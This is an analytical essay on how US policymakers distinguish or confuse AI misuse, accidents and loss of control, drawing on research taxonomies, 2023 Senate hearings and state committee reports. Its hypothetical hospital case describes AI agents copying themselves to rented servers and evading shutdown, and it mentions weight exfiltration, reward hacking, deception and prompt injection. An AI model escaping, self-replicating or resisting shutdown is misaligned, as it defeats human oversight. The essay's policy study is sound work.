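# How policymakers confuse misuse, accident and loss-of-control risks from AI

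## What separates misuse, accidents and loss of control

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by cause. *Misuse* is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with an AI system. An *accident* is unintended harm from a system's error, failure or careless operation, while people can still stop or correct the system. *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Lawmakers and officials have dealt with all three, from the US Senate's hearings in 2023 to the bills before Congress in December 2026, and critics often accuse them of confusing the three. Such confusion would matter because a rule that keeps criminals from using a model may do nothing to prevent harm when a model goes wrong without a criminal involved.

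### One attack on a hospital, with three causes

Policymakers can tell misuse, accidents and loss of control apart by asking three questions. Did a person intend the harm? Did the system do what its operator (whoever set it to work) wanted? Can people still stop the system?

Suppose a hospital's patient records are encrypted overnight through an unpatched server, and surgeons have to cancel the morning's operations. In one version, a criminal told an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to lock the files for ransom. The agent's developer could have prevented this by screening its customers and blocking requests to break into networks.

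In another version, the hospital's own contractor ran a maintenance agent that looks for weak spots by attacking a copy of the network. The agent mistook the live server for the copy and attacked the real files until a technician noticed and switched it off. The contractor could have prevented this by testing the agent in stages and giving it no permission to alter live records.

In a loss-of-control case, a software firm might give a group of AI agents a job unrelated to hospitals, and the agents might copy themselves to rented servers in a dozen countries and break into a hospital's computers for more computing power. Whenever someone shut down one server, the copies elsewhere would keep running. To prevent this, the firm would have had to deny its agents the means to rent servers and copy themselves before they escaped.

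| | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the system do what its operator wanted? | Can people still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's agent (misuse) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance agent (accident) | No | No | Yes |
| Escaped agents (loss of control) | No | No | No |

Patching the server would have helped in every version, so the hospital's security staff may not much care which one occurred. The difference matters to policymakers writing rules for the developer, the contractor or the software firm.

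*Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend. The word is often used as a synonym for loss of control, but the result of misalignment may be an accident if people can stop the system, or a loss of control if they cannot. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment with the developer's aims as sufficient but not necessary for control, since good safety measures might contain even an unaligned system.

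### Where the scheme came from

Researchers were writing about AI accidents well before most legislators took an interest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used "accident" to mean unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. By February 2019, the split between accidents and misuse was common enough that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called it the prevailing approach. They thought it was too narrow and added a third term.

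Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that both perspectives focus only on the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Policymakers then focus on that step too, and punish the culprit or ask the engineer to take more care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add a "structural perspective", which also examines how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how those incentives shape the technology. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. On one reading of history, the railways' interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although nobody misused a train and no train malfunctioned.

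Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident by the definition above, and a better vision system would not have prevented it.

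*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on a talk by Zwetsloot, advises treating structural risk as a lens rather than a separate category, because bad incentives can just as easily lie behind accidents and misuse as behind harms that are neither. The three questions still allow for a purely structural harm. In that case, nobody intended the harm, the system did just what its operator wanted, and people could have stopped it at any time but had reasons not to. Legal scholars had adopted the grouping of accident, misuse and structural risks by the end of 2022, when *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed the three together.

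### Two current ways to divide the field

The International AI Safety Report is a shared survey of the science that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are the effects of wide deployment on such things as jobs and human autonomy. The criminal at the hospital belongs under malicious use. The maintenance agent and the escaped agents both belong under malfunctions, which has separate sections on "reliability challenges" and "loss of control".

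Bengio and colleagues distinguish today's unwanted outputs from loss of control, although they discuss both under one heading, which could mislead a hasty reader. In their loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This requires systems that are capable of undermining human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities. They also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that oversight erodes without any system resisting it.

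In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) Their four areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI system is, because it "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake the system does not know it is causing harm. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, overloads a line that needed maintenance and burns it out.

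Loss of control is not one of the four risk categories in the DeepMind paper. The paper counts a system that actively resists control, when no human meant it to, as misalignment, and puts a gradual handover of political and economic power under structural risks. Misalignment also includes systems that their owners could easily switch off, such as a lending model biased against minorities or a chatbot that flatters its users. Policymakers should not assume that "misalignment" in the DeepMind paper and "loss of control" in the international report cover the same events.

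The DeepMind scheme groups harms that call for similar defences. Shah and colleagues want to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. They want to counter misalignment with better oversight in training and, if that fails, security measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Ordinary safety engineering should handle most mistakes. Uuk and colleagues likewise hold that the defences have to differ because loss of control arises from within the system and misuse comes from outside it.

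A defence against one risk can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to blackmail a hospital. They think some approaches could avoid this trade-off in principle, but it is still a good reason not to treat "AI safety" as a single quantity that a government can increase or decrease.

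### How hard must it be to regain control?

The hardest of the three questions is whether people can still stop the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) complains that even people who write about the subject at length seldom establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in levels, and some parties can have more of it than others. The software firm in the hospital story has lost control of its agents, while a cloud company that can cut off half the rented servers still has some.

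Definitions of loss of control differ a good deal in how much has to go wrong. Uuk and colleagues define it as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That requires less than the international report's definition, and the maintenance agent might meet it in the minutes before the technician arrived. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that the loosest usage includes a chatbot that gets around a guardrail.

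The research organisation Apollo Research found no definition of loss of control that decision-makers could agree on and use, so it proposed three bands in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). *Deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and, at worst, causes human extinction. The international report's definition covers the strict band and at least the bounded cases that are costlier to contain. It excludes deviation, which is an accident under the definitions used here. Some laws and bills use thresholds low enough to include deviation.

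The terms can also overlap, so an official who hears "accidental loss of control" may reasonably wonder whether accidents and loss of control are separate threats. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes "accidental" loss of control, in which society grows too dependent on AI or automated systems spiral out of control together, from "adversarial" loss of control, in which a system works to undermine human control. It proposes circuit breakers for the accidental kind and escalating measures for the adversarial kind.

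### The quarrel over the word "accident"

Some researchers would rather drop the split between accidents and misuse. The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, called it a harmful meme. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.) Krueger expects AI catastrophes to come from reckless and negligent deployment under competitive pressure, much as climate change comes from ordinary selfishness. Krueger argues that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unforeseeable, which excuses developers, and that "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger later added that the objection was more to using the two words as an either-or than to the words themselves.

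Several readers disagreed about what the word implies. One of them, John Wentworth, associated it with industrial accidents, where the risk was typically obvious and nobody dealt with it. Seb Farquhar answered that this did not contradict Krueger. If "accident" implies that nobody was negligent, then harm that is negligent but unintended lies between accident and misuse, and much of the danger may lie there too. Rohin Shah took the other side. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or company did wrong. Shah allowed that outside the deployment of products the word does suggest blamelessness. Krueger thought the 737 MAX a good point but kept one worry, that talk of accidents leads people to ask developers for more care and to overlook the incentives that push them towards less. (Farquhar and Shah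 both went on to co-write the DeepMind paper, as did Dafoe. None of its four areas bears the name "accident".)

Later uses of "accident" give some support to both sides. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) limits accidents to unintentional failures by developers with good intentions who follow "reasonable safety practices", which is the connotation Krueger dislikes. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which it describes as a routine launch that a faulty seal turned into a disaster. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues use the same shuttle, along with Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, to show how organisations drift towards failure, and they argue that AI developers face the same dynamics. System safety engineers use the word without implying anything about blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines an accident as an undesired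 outcome and a hazard as the condition that can lead to one.

The engineers' usage, in which an accident is harm nobody intended, seems the most practical. An accident can then be someone's fault or no one's, and the law already has a separate scale for blame. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post listed its levels in descending order as intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence, and harm nobody could have expected. If the hospital's contractor had known that the agent sometimes mixed up servers and run it anyway, the attack would still be an accident, but a reckless one. Krueger's worry about listeners still applies, because a legislator who hears "accident" as "nobody's fault" may see little reason for a rule, whatever the speaker meant.

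### Cases that belong to two threats

A real event can fit more than one row of the table. For example, someone might deliberately release an agent that nobody can shut down. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the motive could be malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or an attachment to the system that makes its user want to free it. This resembles misuse because a person intended the harm, or at least the release, and the agent did what its operator wanted, at least initially. It is also a loss of control because people can no longer stop the agent, even by arresting whoever released it.

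Rob Bensinger, another of Krueger's commenters, had a rule for a similar case. Under his rule, if a would-be dictator builds an AI and fails to align it, the result counts as an accident because the dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome. The rule makes sense for predicting what happens after the release, but it is a poor guide to prevention because it leaves out the one step that might have worked, keeping the system out of that person's hands. Shah and colleagues do better by stressing that their risk areas overlap and recommending defences from each area involved. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

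The other mixed case is prompt injection, which security staff already know. An attacker hides instructions on a web page, the hospital's maintenance agent reads the page, and the agent attacks the hospital. The attacker intended the harm, the operator did not, and a technician can still switch the agent off. This is misuse carried out through a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues discuss it in their section on reliability, although it begins with a malicious act.

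Because these categories overlap so much, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, competence (whether the model succeeded at something bad or failed at something good) and whether the source is humans or AI systems. Chin also has a reservation about the term *threat model*, which means an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and where someone could stop it. In cybersecurity the term implies an attacker, so an official trained in that field may look for one out of habit, even though some AI risks have none.

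### Conflation, omission and bundling

When critics say that officials confuse these threats, they may mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Conflation* is treating one threat as if it were another. People do this when they pair one threat with the cause or remedy of a different one. Suppose a senator asks what the government would do about agents nobody can shut down, and a witness answers only that companies should check their customers' identities. The witness is conflating two threats, or evading the question in a way that looks the same. The researcher Steven Byrnes described the pattern in a reply to Krueger. When Byrnes tells people about an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes, they assume that the makers wanted it, "even after the first 25 times" he insists otherwise. This is one person's anecdote about ordinary listeners and doesn't prove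 that officials make the same mistake, but it illustrates the mistake to look for.

*Omission* means leaving a threat out, which a list or a speech is enough to establish. There are many reasons to omit a threat, though people often assume the reason is ignorance. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their second edition because, as they said, they had narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Shah and colleagues excluded mistakes because they think them much less likely to cause severe harm, and structural risks because a developer can do little about them alone. Neither group was confused, and an agency that works only on weapons may likewise have nothing to say about faulty maintenance agents. An omission is evidence of confusion only when there is something more, such as an official who maintains that the rules against criminals already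 deal with the missing threat.

*Bundling* means covering several threats with one list, definition or rule, knowingly or not. We can tell from a law's text that its drafters bundled threats, but it is harder to tell whether they did so knowingly. The signs that they did are separate definitions under the common heading, separate duties, or a stated reason for the grouping. The "malfunctions" chapter of the international report clearly shows such signs. Bundling can also be sensible. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would cover all three versions of the hospital attack. Bundling does harm when the *trigger*, the condition that activates a duty or a government power, fits only one of the bundled threats. A bill could name misuse, accidents and loss of control in its preamble but take effect only when a customer makes a forbidden request, in which case it would not cover the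 escaped agents, even if its sponsors understood the difference between the threats.

Loose phrases such as "AI risk" or "rogue AI" don't show whether a speaker means misuse, accidents or loss of control. That becomes clear only from a definition, a proposed remedy or the answer to a follow-up question.

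## The first Senate hearings and staff meetings, 2023

On 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a series of hearings on AI. The US executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration came months later. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the hearing. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a well-known critic of the AI companies. Early in the questioning, Blumenthal seemed to mistake a warning about human extinction for a warning about unemployment, though the full transcript makes this less clear.

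### The question about Altman's nightmare

In his opening remarks, Blumenthal called a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work "perhaps the biggest nightmare" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

Blumenthal first asked about independent laboratories that would test models and label them for accuracy. He then went back to jobs. He quoted Altman as having said that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He ended by asking both what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared the concern about employment.

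The quoted sentence is about superhuman AI, not jobs. It opens Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence". In the next sentence, Altman wrote that he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He distinguished the two dangers more clearly in the post than he later did before the senators.

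Altman answered the question about employment but did not name a nightmare. He said he expected AI to have a significant effect on jobs, though the effect was hard to predict, and he was optimistic about future jobs. He also urged the senators to think of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature". He did not correct Blumenthal's interpretation of his sentence.

Blumenthal then asked the other two witnesses for their reactions. Montgomery began "On the jobs point" and described IBM's training programmes. Marcus also discussed jobs, but ended by saying he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He said Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that he thought it was relevant to find out.

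Blumenthal asked Altman whether he wanted to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", he added. His answer would cover all three versions of the hospital attack, since he didn't specify who or what would cause the harm. Blumenthal thanked him without asking him to elaborate, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked questions next.

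### Did the senator misunderstand, or change the subject?

Blumenthal's words fit the definition of conflation, because he attached a different harm, unemployment, to a sentence about extinction. However, unemployment is a systemic effect of wide deployment rather than misuse, an accident or a loss of control, so even on the least charitable reading the exchange doesn't show that he confused those three.

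Several details suggest that Blumenthal was steering towards jobs, a subject he cared about. He had raised it in his opening remarks, and he referred back to them when he introduced the quotation. He said only that Altman "may" have had jobs in mind, and he put Marcus's challenge to Altman when he could have ignored it. Near the end of the hearing, Altman said it was important to spend time on more capable future systems too. Blumenthal replied that he agreed, having talked to Altman privately before the hearing, and that the danger "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate".

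Steering seems the likelier explanation, perhaps combined with a careless guess about the meaning of a line that he or his staff had found without reading the rest of the post. The transcript is not enough to establish what he privately understood, but it does show that Altman, who was best placed to correct him, had two chances to do so and didn't. Altman may have wanted to avoid talk of extinction, or may simply have answered the easier part of a two-part question.

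### Answers that fitted a different threat

Altman gave other answers that morning that did not quite match the question. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in a Lutheran church. The model's reply directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, a made-up address. That is an accident by the definitions used here, though Klobuchar called it misinformation and then mentioned Russian interference in elections, which is misuse. Altman noted that users could check what the model wrote. He then turned to requests the model refuses and to monitoring that can catch someone who produces such tweets in bulk, but neither would help an honest voter who asked where to go.

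John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community "intentionally or unintentionally could use artificial intelligence to kill all of us". His hypothetical combines misuse with something closer to an accident. Altman proposed safety standards to address it. His one example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. That is a good test for loss of control, and it might catch a system that developers would otherwise release by mistake, but it would not stop someone from using an obedient model to kill people.

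Jon Ossoff of Georgia later asked which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman wanted to answer in writing, but when Ossoff pressed him, he named the ability to manipulate people and the ability to help create new biological agents. This time he left out self-replication. He was speaking off the cuff, so the omission shouldn't count for much, but a senator taking notes would have come away with a different account of the danger from each answer.

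Peter Welch of Vermont, who sat through the whole hearing, told the witnesses that they had all expressed a big fear about "what bad actors can do". No witness objected, though Marcus had spent much of his opening statement on systems that go wrong without a bad actor. He described one chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist, and another that seemed to have played a role in a person's decision to take their own life.

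Loss of control hardly came up. Near the end, Hawley listed the harms as lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and degraded elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?", but moved on to a proposed pause in AI development before anyone could reply. He had limited the list to generative AI "even in its current form", which is a reasonable ground for leaving out a future danger. Marcus had already remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and he thought AI had not yet reached that stage. Altman said it was appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current risks.

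### The July hearing

The subcommittee met again ten weeks later, on 25 July, with witnesses who were more willing to discuss extreme risks. They were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who would later lead the International AI Safety Report; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The committee published the transcript as *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024).

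Blumenthal had read their written testimony, and his opening remarks were quite different from those in May. He said people were riveted by the image of an intelligence "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", perhaps creating viruses or other evils "purposely engineered by people or simply the result of mistakes, not malign intention". The sentence runs misuse, accident and loss of control together. He also wanted research into countermeasures against a system that resists being turned off.

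Each witness then divided up the risks differently. Amodei sorted them by when he expected them to arise, with bias, privacy and misinformation in the short term, misuse of models that are good at science in the medium term, and danger from truly autonomous models in the long term. He concentrated on the medium term. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts and found that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed for a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years.

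Bengio distinguished severe harm that malicious people could cause intentionally from harm that a system could cause unintentionally if its strategies did not match human values. He told the senators to look separately at who has access to a system and whether it acts as intended, two questions that point towards different defences. Russell's subject was the problem of control, as he also explained in his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He asked for a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.

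In the second round of questions, Blumenthal conflated biological misuse with loss of control. He said the witnesses all agreed that "superhuman AI" was perhaps only a couple of years away, and that they described it in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. He said this evoked for him an AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus" or decide by itself to poison Washington's water supply. In their spoken statements, though, the witnesses had connected biological weapons with people who misuse AI. Amodei had given an estimate of two to three years for that misuse, while Bengio had put human-level AI anywhere from a few years to a few decades away. About an hour earlier, Blumenthal had correctly attached the two-year timeline to "some of the biological, most severe dangers".

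This is a better example of conflation than the exchange about jobs, because he gave one threat the date and weapon of another. But he separated the risks later in the same turn, when he asked for countermeasures against harm from "malign actors or mistakes by AI or malign operation of AI itself", which is close to this report's division into misuse, accident and loss of control. Amodei corrected the dates without pointing out the error. He said that biological risks were likely in two to three years and that risks from truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer.

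Blumenthal's proposed remedies are stronger evidence of what he understood, and they mostly fit their threats. When he raised models that anyone can download, his example was a group that had adapted an image generator to make sexual material without people's consent, which is misuse. He suggested requiring companies to report failures, and had in mind the US aviation regulator's accident reports. For a model "spreading like a virus", he suggested the safety brakes Microsoft had proposed and Russell's requirement that people be able to terminate a system.

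Amodei supported the brakes, but he then described a way to recall or modify a model that had passed its tests and later proved unsafe. A recall works only while someone can still reach every copy, so it suits a faulty product better than an escaped model. Blumenthal took up the idea of recalls and soon noted that consumers often ignore recall notices.

The other three senators who spoke asked about neither biological weapons nor systems beyond human control. Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations own the technology. He also asked about the supply of chips from Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan contractors who had screened violent text for OpenAI. The hearing therefore provides evidence from only one senator on whether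 senators could tell these two extreme threats apart.

The summary in the press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, mentions biological threats, nuclear weapons and lost jobs, but not extinction or out-of-control AI. It quotes his call for research "so that we develop countermeasures" but omits the rest of the sentence, which says the countermeasures are for "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". The office printed the full remarks below the summary, but a reporter who used only the summary would have missed his reference to loss of control.

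### Fifty to seventy meetings with staff

Most members of Congress rely on their staff for a subject like this. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath, gives some evidence of what staff heard between the two hearings. In it, Orpheus describes about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus then worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which approved the trip but had not asked for it. Most of the staff who agreed to meet held fairly junior legislative posts.

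Most staffers had no strong views, though Orpheus had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. They were busy, keen to learn and grateful to have someone explain what a large language model was. Some were already worried about AIs like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Many seemed concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it. Only about a tenth of the offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

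In a typical meeting, Orpheus mentioned "global security risks from advanced AI", outlined ideas for regulation, including a licensing system, and waited for questions. Staff asked about extinction, deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China. Orpheus was open about loss of control, but put it "in a longer list of threat models" and rarely made it the main point. Looking back, Orpheus would probably have stressed it more, and later advised others to bring clear explanations of specific threats, "especially misalignment risks".

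This is one advocate's recollection, without notes or transcripts of the meetings. The staff had chosen to answer a mass email, so they were probably more curious than their colleagues. Orpheus also warns that staff are polite to visitors and would not say if a meeting had gone badly. Most importantly, nobody checked what staff took away from the meetings. Orpheus describes staff who had no strong views, which is different from being confused, and gives no instance of a staff member mistaking one threat for another. The account is much better evidence of what the advocate chose to say than of what staff understood.

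### How much came from witnesses and advocates

The experts' vocabulary made the threats harder to separate. In July, Bengio spoke of defending humanity against a "rogue AI", meaning a system that has escaped human control, and later of a "rogue actor" who might build something dangerous in another country. Amodei worried that a "rogue organization" might steal a model. Russell began one point with "on rogue AI, right, the bad actors". He was following up on Bengio's remark about people who ignore the rules, and such people might indeed release a system nobody can stop. But a listener new to the subject could easily conclude that "rogue AI" means an AI used by bad actors. By then Blumenthal was also asking about "rogue nations".

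Advocacy groups differed in how well they separated these risks. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted Congress to act on extreme risks, commended the discussion of existential risks but collected quotations from it under the single heading "global security risks". The Future of Life Institute's statement on the day of the hearing, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), separated them better, attributing catastrophic risks to "misuse, unintended consequences, or misalignment with our ethics and values".

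The experts were not to blame for all of the confusion. Senators who wanted to talk about elections or wages left out loss of control on their own, and Blumenthal was responsible for his mistake about superhuman AI in July, since three witnesses had already told him enough to avoid it. In May, the witnesses seem to have been more to blame than the senators. Altman did not correct a misreading of his own words, answered questions about one threat with safeguards against another, and did not name a cause when asked directly for his worst fear, and only Marcus objected.

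The only evidence from the staff meetings concerns an advocate, Orpheus, who decided to play down the least familiar threat. There is no evidence that officials were confused. Orpheus thought the pressure to do this was widespread, and describes a culture among AI policy advocates in Washington that discouraged people from saying directly what they believed. Some advocates may not have had detailed views to hold back, as Orpheus also met many people who claimed an interest in AI policy but lacked "a basic understanding of various AI safety threat models".

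## What state and local officials wrote and answered, 2020 to 2025

While Congress debated AI without passing a comprehensive law, most US states appointed committees to study the technology and recommend policy. These committees had months to decide what to write, so their published reports are less likely to contain slips than a senator's remarks at a hearing. The reports omit some threats almost entirely, but contain little evidence that the committees confused one threat with another. Researchers also surveyed local officials and state legislators in these years, but their questions could hardly have revealed such confusion.

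### Eighteen reports and 24 kinds of risk

Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, tried to find every such committee. They combined eight terms for a part of state government, two for AI and four for a committee into 64 search phrases, such as "Virginia state legislature AI committee". For each state, they entered the phrases into Google and checked the first ten results until they found a committee in the legislature or the executive. They found one in 31 of the 50 states. Eighteen of those 31 states had published at least one report, and the reports ranged from 5 to 100 pages.

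The researchers wanted to compare the states' concerns with those of scholars, particularly in human-computer interaction. They took the scholars' concerns from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. It was built because people discussing AI risks often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Slattery's team collected existing lists of AI risks and sorted the entries into 24 categories. The state study used the March 2025 version, which drew on 65 documents. By March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

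Migineishvili and colleagues first marked every explicit mention of a risk, challenge or concern in the state reports. They counted a warning that individuals' data might leak, but not a statement that data privacy is important. One researcher then matched each mention to one or more of the 24 categories, consulting the others as needed. For instance, the researcher assigned a warning about biased training data to both unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. A passing mention counted as much as a whole chapter. The team then compared the share of state reports that mentioned each category with the share of the repository's documents that did.

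### What the committees left out

These eight categories relate most directly to misuse, accidents and loss of control. They don't correspond exactly to the three threats, so the second column gives the closest match.

| Category | Nearest threat | State reports (of 18) | Research documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | 0 (0%) | 48% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | All three | 2 (11%) | 25% |
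| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse | 3 (16%) | 57% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Misuse | 9 (50%) | 51% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Misuse | 8 (44%) | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Accident | 4 (22%) | 56% |
| False or misleading information | Accident | 8 (44%) | 37% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Gradual handover of decisions | 1 (5%) | 33% |

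Migineishvili and colleagues give the figure for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 16% in their table but 13% in their text. Only the table can be right, because two of the 18 reports would be 11% and three would be nearly 17%, which the researchers seem to have rounded down.

The repository has no separate category for loss of control. The closest is AI pursuing its own goals, or misalignment. In this category, Slattery and colleagues include systems that deceive people or spread copies of themselves, but also milder cases such as "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. So a zero here means no committee named even the milder cases as a risk. Loss of human agency is closer to the passive loss of control that the International AI Safety Report set aside.

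Two committee reports mentioned "dangerous capabilities", and might still have touched on systems escaping human control under that heading. Slattery and colleagues define the category by what a system could do, and say the resulting harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or a failure in the system, so the two mentions could be about any of these. The repository also has a second scheme, which sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The first two criteria come much closer to separating misuse from accidents, but the state study did not use this scheme.

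The committees' omissions depended more on the scale of the harm than on its cause. Among forms of misuse, they wrote about fraud or disinformation roughly as often as the researchers did, but rarely about weapons or mass harm. They also covered accidents. Eight reports mentioned false information, and nine warned that systems perform worse for some groups of people than for others, a warning found in only 17% of the research documents. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the reports underemphasised "high-risk, low-likelihood scenarios". This explains the figures for weapons and for AI with its own goals fairly well, but not why only four committees mentioned a general lack of reliability, which is not an unlikely problem.

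The gap on reliability was also not statistically significant in the study, although it was wider than the gap on human agency, which was. The test compared the mix of risks in the two sets of documents, and the state reports covered fewer risks overall. By the study's percentages, the average report mentioned about six of the 24 categories and the average research document about eight. The threshold for significance was also loose enough that, across 24 categories, a few gaps might have met it by chance alone. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the absence of AI pursuing its own goals from all 18 state reports. If committees had written about that risk as often as the researchers did, about nine of the reports would have mentioned it.

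### Why the gaps are mainly omissions

The counts record whether a report mentions a risk, so they can show that a committee left one out. They can't show that the committee confused one risk with another, because they don't record what it thought would cause or prevent the harm.

The method could even hide confusion. If a committee had warned that criminals might make an AI system escape, and had proposed checking customers' identities to stop systems from escaping by themselves, the coder could have filed the passage under both cyberattacks and AI pursuing its own goals. The committee would then have appeared to know about two separate risks.

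Many committees also had a narrow remit. Ten of the 18 cited government operations as a reason for their work. Indiana's task force studied how state agencies use AI, and Oklahoma's report is a strategy for supporting state agencies. Wisconsin's task force dealt with the workforce, while South Dakota's committee also had to consider children's access to the internet. A committee deciding whether a state office should use a chatbot has little reason to discuss biological weapons, but it needs to know whether the chatbot works. A narrow remit is therefore a poor reason for saying little about reliability.

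We shouldn't expect 48% from well-informed committees either, because Slattery and colleagues chose documents whose purpose was to classify AI risks. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison lopsided. Even so, more than half of those specialist documents left out AI pursuing its own goals, and it would be odd to conclude that the people who wrote them had confused it with something else.

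### "Misuse" without a definition

The better evidence of muddle is in the committees' recommendations. Migineishvili and colleagues found that many of these used words such as "misuse", "high-risk" and "transparency" without saying what they would mean in practice. One state's advice was simply to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". (The study attributes this to Alaska, which had no committee according to the study's own map. The researchers abbreviate Arkansas as "AK", so the advice is probably from Arkansas.)

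A law against misuse would clearly apply to the criminal who told an agent to lock the hospital's files. It might not apply to the contractor whose maintenance agent attacked the live server, though many people would call that misuse too, since the contractor used the agent badly. A legislator drafting a bill from this recommendation would have to guess whether the committee meant to cover the contractor.

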